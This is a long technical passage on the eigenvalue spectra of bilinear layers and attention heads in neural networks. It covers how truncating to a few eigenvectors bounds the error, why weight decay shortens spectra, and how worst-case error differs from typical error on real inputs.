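| n + s, negation with negative sentiment | 2 | 0 | 1.24 |
| n − s, negation with positive sentiment | 0 | 2 | −1.32 |

The not-good feature requires both negation and the right sentiment, and the wrong sentiment lowers its output. Since the not-bad direction is nearly the reverse of the not-good one, the −1.32 in the last row becomes a strong positive output for the not-bad feature. One pair of eigenvectors can therefore represent both features. Pearce and colleagues found that the real input features are scattered around these ideal positions but form the expected clusters. The axes of the clusters also match two directions they computed separately, which are the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good" and the layer's input when a text begins with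 "not".

They then compared the output of these two eigenvectors with the feature's actual activation and found a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature was active. At 0.76, the best linear fit to the two eigenvectors' output accounts for 58% of the variance in the activation. The other 510 eigenvalues have a noticeable combined effect, even though the two outliers explain the logic of the circuit.

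### What a random matrix would look like

Any large matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so a top eigenvalue doesn't by itself show that training has produced structure. Pearce and colleagues therefore plotted the negation feature's spectrum next to that of a random symmetric matrix, whose independent Gaussian entries have the same standard deviation as those of the feature's matrix.

The eigenvalues of such a matrix follow the semicircle law, which the physicist Eugene Wigner discovered in the 1950s. If the matrix has n rows and its entries have mean zero and standard deviation s, then for large n the eigenvalues fill the interval from −2s√n to 2s√n. Their density at λ is

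√(4ns² − λ²) / (2πns²),

which traces a half circle when suitably scaled. The typical size is easy to check. The squared eigenvalues add up to the squared Frobenius norm, about n²s², so the average squared eigenvalue is ns² and its square root is s√n. The semicircle ends at twice this value. Individual entries are random, but the edge is sharp, and an eigenvalue well outside it is very unlikely to come from independent random entries.

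Truncation works poorly when the eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution. For a matrix with n = 512 rows, keeping ten eigenvectors leaves a τ of about 94% of the largest eigenvalue, keeping 51 leaves about 80%, and keeping 256 still leaves 40%. The effective rank, meaning the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, is about 0.72n, or 369.

For the negation feature, Pearce and colleagues report that interactions between different input features typically have a standard deviation of 0.004. If the entries of the 512 × 512 interaction matrix have the same standard deviation, the semicircle ends at about 0.18. The outlying eigenvalues at 0.62 and −0.66 are roughly three and a half times as far from zero as that edge, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

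The same number gives a rough estimate of the tail. With a standard deviation of 0.004, the squared entries add up to about 4.2, and the two outliers contribute only 0.8 of this. About 80% of the squared Frobenius norm would then come from the discarded eigenvalues. If these follow a semicircle, τ after two eigenvectors is about 0.16, a quarter of the largest eigenvalue. The estimate relies on one rounded number, and the actual tail may have a different shape. But it fits the correlation of 0.76, which also suggests two strong eigenvectors on top of a broad background.

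A Gaussian matrix is also a fairly weak baseline. The matrices W, V and P of a trained layer weight some directions more heavily than others, which could produce outlier eigenvalues even for a meaningless output direction. A stricter test would compare meaningful output directions with random ones in the same trained layer and check whether the eigenvalues fall off faster for the meaningful ones.

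### Correlations for many features

Pearce and colleagues picked the negation circuit by hand, but they also tested features in bulk in the TinyStories model and two larger models. One of the larger models has 162 million parameters and 12 layers, and the other has 335 million parameters and 16 layers. Both were trained on about 32 billion tokens from the web collection FineWeb. In each of the three models, they chose one bilinear layer about two thirds of the way up. For every feature of a sparse autoencoder on that layer's output, they computed the interaction matrix, kept the top eigenvectors, and correlated the truncated output with the feature's true activation on all inputs where the feature was active.

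The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. For nine randomly chosen features of the largest model, the two-eigenvector correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven were above 0.75. Correlations were generally low only for features with small activations. Including inputs on which a feature was inactive generally lowered the correlation, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise.

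These are the broadest results for language models so far, and they are encouraging for anyone who wants to know roughly what makes a feature active. But they do not bound the error, for several reasons.

Correlation does not depend on scale or offset. If the exact activations on three inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the truncated outputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is 1, but the largest error is 2.7.

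The correlation is also measured only on the inputs in the sample. For example, suppose a layer has two eigenvalues of 1, and no input in the dataset has a component along the second eigenvector. Keeping only the first eigenvector then gives a correlation of 1, even though τ is also 1, as large as the largest eigenvalue.

Measuring error only on inputs where the feature is active misses almost all of one kind of error. Suppose the tail contains a large negative eigenvalue that normally keeps the feature off. The truncated layer wrongly predicts a strong activation on the inputs where this eigenvalue suppresses the feature, but the measurement excludes those inputs because the feature is inactive on them.

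The correlation can also mislead by being low when τ is small. If a feature's activation always lies between 1.00 and 1.02 when it is active, errors of 0.02 are enough to destroy the correlation, although the truncated output is within 2% of the right value. This may partly explain why weakly active features score badly.

### Does low rank belong to the layer or to the direction?

A layer has a separate spectrum for each output direction, and Pearce and colleagues found that the choice of directions matters a great deal. They trained five sparse autoencoders on the output of the 12th layer of their largest model. Each autoencoder had a feature count 16 times the model's width and trained for twice as long as the one before. The table gives the average correlation for two eigenvectors on active inputs, along with two standard measures of an autoencoder's quality. Normalized error measures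 how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the layer's output, and loss recovered is the share of the model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces that output.

| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Normalized error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

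The usual quality measures changed by about 10%, but the correlation more than tripled. In the briefly trained autoencoders, the features formed a high-correlation group and a low-correlation group. With longer training, the low-correlation group gradually disappeared, which Pearce and colleagues describe as a hidden transition near convergence. How often a feature was active was only weakly related to how well two eigenvectors approximated it.

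The layer's weights were identical in all five cases, so the layer alone can't account for the improvement. From the shortest run alone, one would have concluded that two eigenvectors explain almost nothing about this layer.

The increase has two possible explanations. Longer training may find output directions with shorter spectra, in which case low rank would be evidence that the autoencoder has found the units in which the layer computes. The interaction matrices are not used to train the autoencoder, so nothing in its training directly favors directions with a few large eigenvalues, and such agreement would be hard to dismiss as an artifact. Alternatively, the spectra may change little while the features become active on a cleaner set of inputs, which would raise the correlation without shrinking the tail. Comparing τ with the largest eigenvalue at each stage of training would distinguish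 the two explanations, but Pearce and colleagues did not publish the eigenvalues for the five autoencoders.

Some features also have few data points. Pearce and colleagues computed the correlations from 100,000 activations and left out features that were active fewer than ten times. With only ten data points, two unrelated quantities often have a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction, so individual correlations for rare features are unreliable. Averages over thousands of features are more reliable.

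Algebra partly explains why the chosen output direction matters. If two output directions each have an interaction matrix with two nonzero eigenvalues, their sum generally has four, so a mix of many such directions generally has many. Oozeer and colleagues observed this in Bimpala. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's internal activations, to detect whether the cheese was at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with the cheese there and 2,000 without. They split the probe's weights into directions across channels. The most important direction explained 30% of the variance, and they needed 16 to explain 90%. In the bilinear convolution that writes to the probe, a single channel had two nonzero eigenvalues, while the probe's top direction, which mixes many channels, had many.

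In this case the directions with the shortest spectra were the less useful ones. A single channel has two nonzero eigenvalues whatever the network has learned, and Oozeer and colleagues call the channels an uninformative basis. A short spectrum is therefore interesting only if the layer's architecture didn't force it and there is separate reason to think the direction is meaningful.

### Other trained models

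A few eigenvalues also stand out in most spectra from other kinds of models, but the evidence is uneven. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, put a mild nonlinearity back into the gate to make training more efficient. They computed interaction matrices from the weights as if the gate were still linear. On MNIST, they report that the first few eigenvectors for a digit matter far more than the rest, but they show the eigenvalues only as plots. The leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a true bilinear layer.

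The error bound doesn't apply to this layer, because the layer's output is no longer xᵀQx. With Abohwo and Mosen's settings, a gate value of 2 shrinks to about 1, so a hidden unit with that value produces about half of what the quadratic form gives. Keeping all the eigenvalues would still leave an error that τ doesn't measure.

The 2025 blog post *Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis* applies the method to biology. One of its models uses the activity of 10,000 genes to predict the type of a cell from a developing mouse pancreas, with about 90% accuracy on validation data. For insulin-producing beta cells, the post states that the first eigenvalue dominates but gives no values. The model has 128 hidden units, so at most 256 of the 10,000 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

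The post's derivation also contains a step that would make spectra look shorter than they are. It multiplies the output matrix P into W and V separately, which replaces P(Wx ⊙ Vx) with PWx ⊙ PVx, in general a different function. With two hidden units and P = (1, 1), for example, this turns a sum of two products into a product of two sums. After the replacement, every output is a single product, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues regardless of what the model learned. The post later interprets a third eigenvector for one drug response, so its code may not follow the derivation. Without the eigenvalues, the post's claim about beta cells is weak evidence.

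*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise measurement of a somewhat different object. The researchers trained networks to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. For each possible answer, they tabulated the network's score for all 97 × 97 pairs of inputs, subtracted the row and column averages, and computed the singular values of the table. In bilinear and other gated networks, about 25 dimensions held 90% of what they call the interaction energy. If energy means squared singular values, discarding the other 10% gives a relative Frobenius error of 0.32. This limits the total size of the tail but does not determine τ.

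Nema and colleagues attribute the decline to multiplication itself, which they describe as relatively low-rank. However, the table of correct responses for any single nonzero answer has a flat spectrum. Each number from 1 to 96 has exactly one partner that gives that answer, so the table has a single 1 in each of those rows and columns, and 96 equal singular values. The network can use fewer dimensions because it only has to give the right answer the highest score, not reproduce the table. A bilinear layer doesn't always learn the more compact solution. On modular addition, the bilinear network's tables had a Fourier entropy of about 3.5, equivalent to an even spread over 33 frequencies, while a ReLU network's entropy was below 2, equivalent to fewer than eight.

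### Attention heads in public language models

The largest survey of spectra is O'Desky's *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (2026), which covers attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others. An attention head scores a pair of words with vectors x and y as xᵀLy, where L is a product of two trained matrices. O'Desky analyzed L for 9,512 heads in 14 public models, from a reduced version of GPT-2 to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

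These forms are closely related to bilinear layers. When a word attends to itself, the score, ignoring position terms, is xᵀLx, which is the output of a bilinear layer with as many hidden units as the head dimension (64, 80 or 128 in these models). Only the symmetric part of L affects that score. The antisymmetric part also affects the score between two different words, so the error from truncating the symmetric part alone doesn't bound the error of a head.

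O'Desky summarizes each form by a "profile" of four numbers that add up to 1. One is the antisymmetric part's share of the squared Frobenius norm. The others describe how closely the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part balance, and which side has the excess. In 13 of the 14 models, the profiles gather near those of rank-one forms. Profiles measure symmetry and balance rather than rank, so this doesn't show that the forms have low rank. A large random matrix has almost the same profile as the single product x₁y₂, because in both cases the antisymmetric part has half of the squared norm and the eigenvalues balance.

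O'Desky measures rank with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. It equals 1 for a rank-one form and the head dimension for a flat spectrum. The median over all heads was 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads had a value below 2. The effective rank defined earlier uses the singular values instead of their squares, so it is at least as large for every head. The eigenvalues of the symmetric parts also don't seem to fall off quickly. O'Desky proves that, because of how heads are built, half of the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and half are negative. In 94% of heads, the distributions fitted to the two halves both peak away from zero, so most of the nonzero eigenvalues are moderate in size.

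A few eigenvectors would therefore describe a typical attention head poorly. This is consistent with the results for sparse autoencoder features, because the architecture fixes a head's score, while researchers choose a bilinear layer's output directions for their meaning. But it shows that training on language doesn't automatically produce low-rank forms, even in models far larger than any bilinear model examined so far.

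None of these studies reports τ or an error bound for a trained bilinear layer, although τ could be read directly from the eigenvalues that Pearce and colleagues and Oozeer and colleagues computed to plot their spectra.

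## Why would training produce a short spectrum, and when does it stay flat?

The formula of a bilinear layer does not favor a few large eigenvalues over many small ones. The best-understood cause of a short spectrum is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the summed squared weights to the loss. For a bilinear layer with one output, the L2 penalty acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, and such a penalty sets small eigenvalues to exactly zero.

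### From squared weights to absolute eigenvalues

In a layer with one output whose output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, training changes only W and V. A hidden unit with rows w and v has eigenvalues (w · v ± |w||v|)/2, whose absolute values add up to |w||v|. This product is at most (|w|² + |v|²)/2, with equality when the rows have the same length.

The sum of absolute eigenvalues is the trace norm, which the literature on training usually calls the nuclear norm. Like any norm, it obeys the triangle inequality, so its value for Q is at most the total over the hidden units:

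Σᵢ |λᵢ| ≤ Σ_h |w_h||v_h| ≤ ½ (‖W‖² + ‖V‖²),

where ‖ · ‖ is the Frobenius norm. A layer reaches equality throughout if each eigenvector has its own hidden unit, with both rows equal to √|λᵢ| vᵢ up to a sign. Given enough hidden units, the cheapest weights that produce Q therefore satisfy

min ½ (‖W‖² + ‖V‖²) = Σᵢ |λᵢ|.

To see why this removes small eigenvalues, suppose that the loss is half the squared Frobenius distance between Q and some target matrix. Adding μ times the sum of absolute eigenvalues moves each eigenvalue toward zero by μ and stops it there, an operation called soft thresholding. A penalty of μ/2 times the sum of squared eigenvalues would instead divide each one by 1 + μ. With μ = 0.1:

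| Target eigenvalue | With the absolute penalty | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The absolute penalty pushes every eigenvalue toward zero with the same strength, however small the eigenvalue is. An eigenvalue stays at zero if setting it to zero raises the rest of the loss by less than it lowers the penalty. The squared penalty pushes more weakly as an eigenvalue shrinks, so it never brings the eigenvalue exactly to zero.

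The same algebra applies to attention, which also multiplies two separately learned matrices, the query and key matrices. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) cites theory linking weight decay on these two matrices to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 and OLMo language models, more weight decay lowered the rank of the query-key products and of the corresponding value products, while longer training did not.

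### Where real training departs from the formula

Most training also changes the output weights and applies decay to them. The size of a unit's contribution is then the product of three lengths, s = |c||w||v|, and the smallest possible half-sum of their squares is (3/2)s^(2/3). This penalty rises steeply near zero, so it discourages weak units even more than the absolute penalty does. It also favors merging units. If features a and b are each 0 or 1 and never occur together, a² + b² equals (a + b)². The penalty is 3 for two units that compute the squares separately, but about 2.4 for one unit that computes (a + b)². The merged version has one eigenvalue of 2 instead of two eigenvalues of 1, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 if both features ever occur together. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to mix unrelated features more often in language models, whose inputs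 are sparse. A short spectrum can therefore come from mixing as well as from a simple computation.

The derivation above needs the same L2 penalty on every weight, so it holds only approximately for AdamW, which Pearce and colleagues used to train their models. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size but does not divide the decay, so a weight with large gradients behaves as if it had a heavier penalty than a weight with small ones. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) instead shrinks the singular values directly. Its language models, with 124 to 500 million parameters, lost less from low-rank compression than models with standard decay and the same validation loss, so standard decay evidently leaves some rank that could be removed.

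Normalization can cancel the effect of weight decay entirely. If a normalization step immediately undoes any rescaling of a weight matrix, decay shrinks the matrix without changing what the network computes, so the loss does not lead training to restore the large components rather than the small ones. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) makes this argument for attention and proposes replacing standard weight decay with a nuclear-norm-like decay. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, the effective rank of the query and key matrices collapsed quickly. This problem affects a bilinear layer in a standard transformer less, because the transformer normalizes the layer's input and then adds the layer's output to a running total, where the output's scale matters.

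The formula describes the single best setting of the weights. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies a Bayesian version of training, which averages over all settings according to how well they fit. This version's effective penalty on a product of two matrices resembles the squared penalty for small singular values and the absolute penalty only for large ones. If noisy training behaves like such an average, it could leave a tail of small eigenvalues that an exact minimum would not have.

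### What spectrum does the theory predict?

*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) derives the whole spectrum for a simplified layer with quadratic activations. Each hidden unit squares one linear map of the input, so the layer is bilinear with W = V. The network has one output, at least as many hidden units as inputs, and fixed output weights. Its inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and its targets are the outputs of another quadratic network with added noise. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L2 penalty.

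Erba and colleagues prove that for large networks the trained matrix has the eigenvalues one would get from a simple recipe:

1. Take the target's matrix.
2. Add a random symmetric Gaussian matrix of strength δ, which stands for label noise and the shortage of data.
3. Apply soft thresholding to the eigenvalues, with a threshold that depends on the weight decay.

With all output weights equal to +1, the network can produce only nonnegative eigenvalues. An appendix extends the result to networks with enough output weights of both +1 and −1, where soft thresholding applies to both positive and negative eigenvalues. Once there are as many hidden units as inputs, further units don't change the result, provided the decay is rescaled to match. Every local minimum is also a global one, so gradient descent finds these solutions whenever it converges to a minimum. Simulated spectra with 400 inputs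 matched the predicted ones.

The bias toward low rank remains even when the decay is vanishingly small. Without label noise, about 3m*d examples are enough to recover exactly a target with m* patterns, provided m* is far below the number of inputs d. For ten patterns and 512 inputs, that is 15,360 examples for a matrix with 131,328 distinct entries.

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, apply the same recipe to targets whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ above 1/2. The spectrum of the trained network then depends on how much data and decay it gets:

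| Training conditions, with label noise | Predicted spectrum |
|---|---|
| Too little data | Zero, or nearly all zero |
| Moderate data, strong decay | A few outliers, with the rest exactly zero |
| Moderate data, weak decay | Outliers above a bulk of small eigenvalues |
| About d² examples, weak decay | A wide semicircular bulk that dominates everything else |
| Very large amounts of data | A slightly perturbed copy of the target's spectrum |

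The outliers are features the network has learned, and the bulk is noise it has fitted. Features weaker than the bulk stay hidden in it. Where the bulk significantly harms accuracy, the best decay is just strong enough to remove it, so the same amount of regularization gives both the best accuracy and a short spectrum.

Training can produce a flat spectrum even when the target's spectrum is short, if the number of examples is close to the number of free entries in the matrix. The network can then only just fit every label, including the noise, and doing so takes large weights in every direction. In Erba and colleagues' version with eigenvalues of both signs, this happens at about d²/2 examples, or 131,000 for 512 inputs.

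With enough data, the tail of the spectrum depends on the task. Its density falls as x^(−1−1/γ), or equivalently, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ). After ten eigenvectors, τ is 0.8% of the largest eigenvalue for γ = 2, 9% for γ = 1 and 24% for γ = 0.6. When the target is complicated, weight decay can't shorten the spectrum without making the network less accurate.

Some of these predictions go beyond what is proved, because the underlying equations are rigorous only when the number of examples grows in proportion to d² and the decay stays constant. Defilippis and colleagues assume that the equations hold more widely, and simulations with up to 800 inputs agree closely. A larger limitation is that real layers differ from the model in having many outputs, structured inputs and usually a different loss. The theory explains how outliers and a bulk can arise, but we can't use its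 formulas to calculate τ for a trained language model.

### What regularization did to digit classifiers

Pearce and colleagues' experiments on MNIST agree with the theory about weight decay. More decay lowered the effective rank of the interaction matrices and removed much of the long tail, while the leading eigenvectors changed little. In their workshop paper, decay alone reduced accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, and using both left accuracy where it had been with neither.

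The amount of weight decay differs between their models. At the start of training, the standard setting for the digit classifiers, multiplied by the learning rate, shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, compared with 0.01% for the TinyStories language model. Short spectra in the digit classifiers are therefore weak evidence about the language model, and the difference between digits and text makes that evidence weaker still.

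Shifting the training images at random raised the rank instead. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, the network learned separate eigenvectors for the same stroke at different positions. An eigenvector is a fixed pattern of pixels, and a stroke moved by several pixels may barely overlap with the original, so one eigenvector can't detect it everywhere. There are 225 possible shifts, and although neighboring ones overlap, a classifier that handles all of them needs many more patterns. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no visible effect on the features.

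Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves about how noise added to the input images affects the spectrum. They write in the main text that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, but in the appendix they cite for this, they report that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay decreases it. The appendix is more credible because it contains the measurement of effective rank. Noise did make the eigenvectors themselves sparser, meaning that they involved fewer pixels, and Pearce and colleagues may have confused this sparsity with low rank in the main text.

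A short calculation also favors the appendix. If independent Gaussian noise of variance s² reaches each input of a layer trained on squared error, then averaging over the noise shifts the output by a constant and adds

4s²|Qx|² + 2s⁴‖Q‖²

to the loss. Both terms depend on squared eigenvalues. Ten eigenvalues of 0.1 have the same absolute sum as a single eigenvalue of 1, but their squares add up to only a tenth as much. Noise should therefore spread the output over more eigenvectors. The actual classifiers have an embedding before the bilinear layer and a different loss, so the calculation suggests a reason for the measurement but doesn't prove it.

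### Modular addition, where every eigenvalue matters equally

Some tasks have a flat spectrum even without noise. One example is addition modulo a prime p, where a network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. The input has 2p entries, with a 1 marking the value of a in the first half and another marking the value of b in the second half.

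Suppose the score for answer r is 2 when r is correct and 0 otherwise. The simplest interaction matrix Q for r has a 1 at each position that pairs an entry for a with the entry for b = r − a, and zeros elsewhere. Each row and column contains a single 1, so Q is a symmetric permutation matrix. It swaps the entries in p pairs, and each swap contributes one eigenvalue of +1 and one of −1. For p = 113, the spectrum has 113 eigenvalues of +1 and 113 of −1.

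Truncation doesn't work here, because τ stays at 1, the size of the largest eigenvalue, until all 226 eigenvectors are kept. Real inputs have squared length 2, so the error bound is 2, the full score of a correct answer. Two different values of a never occur together, so the entries of Q for their interaction can be anything. But the block of Q that connects a with b is a permutation matrix, whose 113 singular values are all 1. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, τ is therefore at least 1 if one keeps fewer than 113 eigenvectors, whatever the free entries are.

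Yet the matrix has a short description. The exact score is

2/p + (4/p) Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − r)/p),

with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For p = 113 that is a constant and 56 waves of equal strength. The same waves serve all 113 answers, and only the shift r changes. Listing the eigenvectors separately for every answer would give 25,538 of them. An eigenvalue routine may not even reveal the waves. When eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is equally valid, so the routine can return arbitrary mixtures.

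As in modular multiplication, a trained network only has to rank the correct answer first, so it can use fewer frequencies. Since p is prime, one frequency is enough in principle. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. Turning such a small lead into a confident prediction takes very large weights, which weight decay discourages. Adding a second frequency, k = 11, increases the lead from 0.0015 to 0.16. Each new frequency also uses weights, so training should settle on an intermediate number. A network with five equally strong frequencies would have 20 nonzero eigenvalues per answer instead of 226. Those 20 would still be equally large, so keeping only 19 would leave τ unchanged.

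Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with a hidden width of 64, biases and normalization on this task with p = 113. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.06 for 100,000 steps and trained on 60% of the 12,769 pairs. The network got the training pairs right almost immediately, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed at chance and later jumped to 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking. The Fourier frequencies kept changing after the jump and settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest level. An eigenvector analysis made right after the jump would therefore describe a solution that was still changing.

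This network could not have learned the exact scores, because the scores for 113 answers are 113 independent functions of the input and a layer of width 64 can't produce that many. Each frequency needs two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so the layer could represent at most 32 of the 56 frequencies. Weight decay may have reduced the number further, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report the eigenvalues.

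### A tail made of other features

In a language model, one layer computes thousands of features, and the penalty on absolute eigenvalues no longer applies to each feature separately. Suppose a hidden unit gives one output an eigenvalue of 1, which has a penalty of 1.5 under the three-way formula. If the same unit also gives a second output an eigenvalue of 0.1, the penalty rises by only 0.005, whereas a separate unit for that eigenvalue would add 0.32. Once a unit is used for one feature, weight decay does very little to stop it from adding small eigenvalues to others.

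Leakage is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, as with the 2,048 features and 512 dimensions of the TinyStories model, because the output directions can't all be at right angles. Let feature j have its own interaction matrix Q_j, and let the layer write the result along a direction d_j of length one. Someone who reads the output along d_i then finds

Q = Q_i + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) Q_j.

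The sum contains the computations of all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature i. For random directions in 512 dimensions, a squared overlap averages 1/512, so the 2,047 squared overlaps total about 4. No arrangement of the directions can bring this total, averaged over all features, below 3.

Suppose also that every feature has two eigenvalues like those of the negation feature, 0.62 and −0.66, and that the features' input patterns are unrelated. The feature's own matrix then has a squared Frobenius norm of 0.82, and the other features contribute about 3.3, or 80% of the total. The earlier estimate for the negation feature also put 80% in its tail. Both figures are rough, and the agreement may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that sharing could produce a tail of that size without any fitted noise.

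The eigenvectors of such a tail would be hard to interpret, because eigenvectors must be orthogonal, whereas the patterns of different features can overlap. Each tail eigenvector would blend pieces of many features and resemble none of them. As with the waves in modular addition, other terms might describe the tail better, in this case a list of the other features and their overlaps.

A tail of fitted noise should shrink with more data or better-chosen decay, while a tail of leakage from other features should remain for as long as the features share the space. One could also subtract the other features' leading terms, weighted by their overlaps, from the interaction matrix. If τ dropped sharply, most of the tail would be the other features' computation.

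## Does a small worst-case error mean a small error on typical inputs?

A truncated layer can have a small worst-case error and still get most of its output wrong on typical inputs. The output reaches the largest eigenvalue, and the error reaches its worst case τ, only when the input lies along a single eigenvector. Most inputs spread over many eigenvectors, so hundreds of small discarded eigenvalues can together contribute more to the output than the few large ones that were kept.

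### The error on a random input

The simplest typical input is a vector x of length one that is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions. Its squared projections pᵢ = (vᵢ · x)² add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The mean error is then

E[e(x)] = tr(T)/d,

where E stands for the average over inputs and the trace tr(T) is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, signs included.

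For the spread we also need the averages of pᵢ² and pᵢpⱼ. The easiest route is a vector g with independent standard Gaussian entries, which is a random direction multiplied by an independent random length. The average of gᵢ⁴ is 3, the average of gᵢ²gⱼ² is 1, and so the average of |g|⁴ is 3d + d(d − 1) = d(d + 2). Dividing out the length gives

E[pᵢ²] = 3/(d(d + 2)) and E[pᵢpⱼ] = 1/(d(d + 2)).

The mean squared error is (2‖T‖² + tr(T)²)/(d(d + 2)), where ‖ · ‖ is the Frobenius norm. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves

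Var[e(x)] = 2(‖T‖² − tr(T)²/d) / (d(d + 2)).

In *Variance Reduction for Matrix Computations with Applications to Gaussian Processes*, Mathur, Moka and Botev (2021) prove the same formula from the known distribution of the squared coordinates. They wanted to estimate the trace of a matrix too large to write down, by evaluating its quadratic form at random vectors.

The worst error depends only on τ, which doesn't appear in this variance. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that for inputs on a sphere, the variance depends only on how far the eigenvalues lie from their mean. Replacing the discarded eigenvalues with a single number, as in the midpoint correction, can therefore reduce the typical error too. The mean of the discarded eigenvalues minimizes the mean squared error. For the tail 0.4, −0.3,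 0.2, 0.1, the mean is 0.1 and the midpoint is 0.05.

### A small τ with a large typical error

An invented spectrum for a layer with 512 inputs has one eigenvalue of +0.65, one of −0.65, 255 of +0.05 and 255 of −0.05. Keeping only the first two leaves a τ of 0.05, less than 8% of the largest eigenvalue, so the description looks accurate by the worst-case bound.

The truncated description is poor on random inputs. The positive and negative eigenvalues balance, so the kept and discarded parts each have zero trace, and each part's variance is proportional to its squared Frobenius norm. The two large eigenvalues contribute 2 × 0.65² = 0.845 to the total squared norm, and the tail contributes 510 × 0.05² = 1.275, so the tail accounts for 60% of the output's variance. The two parts are uncorrelated here, so the truncated output has a correlation of √(0.845/2.12), or 0.63, with the exact output.

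On unit-norm inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0040 for the exact output and 0.0031 for the error. Both are small because a random input puts only about 1/512 of its squared length along any one eigenvector. RMS normalization multiplies the output, the error and the worst-case bound by 512, giving a typical output of 2.1, a typical error of 1.6 and a bound of 25.6. The typical error is far below the bound but still more than three quarters the size of the typical output.

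Three tails at this width show how loosely τ and the typical error are connected:

| Discarded eigenvalues | τ | Mean error | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 of +0.05 and 255 of −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| 510 of +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0498 | 0.0002 |
| One of +0.65 | 0.65 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 |

In the second row, every random input has almost the worst possible error, but the error is the same each time, so subtracting a constant removes it. The last row, with its single large eigenvalue, has a worst-case error 13 times that of the first row but a smaller typical error.

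The invented spectrum resembles the negation feature studied by Pearce and colleagues, where a two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The match may be a coincidence, since they measured the correlation on text rather than random inputs. By the rough estimate given earlier, the tail holds 80% of that feature's squared Frobenius norm, which would imply a correlation of only about 0.45 on random inputs. The measured value could be higher because text lies more along the leading eigenvectors than random vectors do, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

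### How rare are the large errors?

Two tails with the same standard deviation can differ greatly in how often they produce an error several times that size. The Hanson–Wright inequality describes the difference. *Sparse Hanson-Wright inequalities for subgaussian quadratic forms* (2015) states it for a vector x whose entries are independent, have mean zero, and take extreme values about as rarely as Gaussian numbers do. If K measures the scale of the entries, then for every t > 0 the probability that xᵀTx differs from its mean by more than t is at most

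2 exp( −c · min( t²/(K⁴‖T‖²), t/(K²τ) ) ),

where c is a fixed positive constant. For small t the first term in the minimum applies. The Frobenius norm then sets the scale, and the probability falls off like the edge of a bell curve. Beyond t = K²‖T‖²/τ the second term applies, and the probability falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on τ.

With Gaussian inputs, the error of the balanced tail in the table lies more than five standard deviations from its mean about once in a million inputs, compared with about once in 220 for the tail with a single eigenvalue of 0.65. A large τ alongside a small Frobenius norm therefore indicates occasional large errors.

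The Hanson-Wright inequality is well established. *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration* (2013) gives a modern proof that fixes a weak point in the original proof, and *An Elementary Proof of The Hanson-Wright Inequality* (2025) gives a simpler one. The inequality is less useful for certifying a particular layer, because it leaves the constant c unspecified and assumes independent entries, which a real network's activations don't have.

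### Busy and silent directions

Real inputs fill neither the space nor the sphere evenly. Images have dark borders and connected strokes, and a language model's activations favor some directions heavily. The average contribution of an eigenvector to the output is

λᵢ E[(vᵢ · x)²] = λᵢ vᵢᵀCvᵢ, with C = E[xxᵀ].

The matrix C holds the average product of every pair of inputs, and it equals the covariance matrix when the inputs have mean zero.

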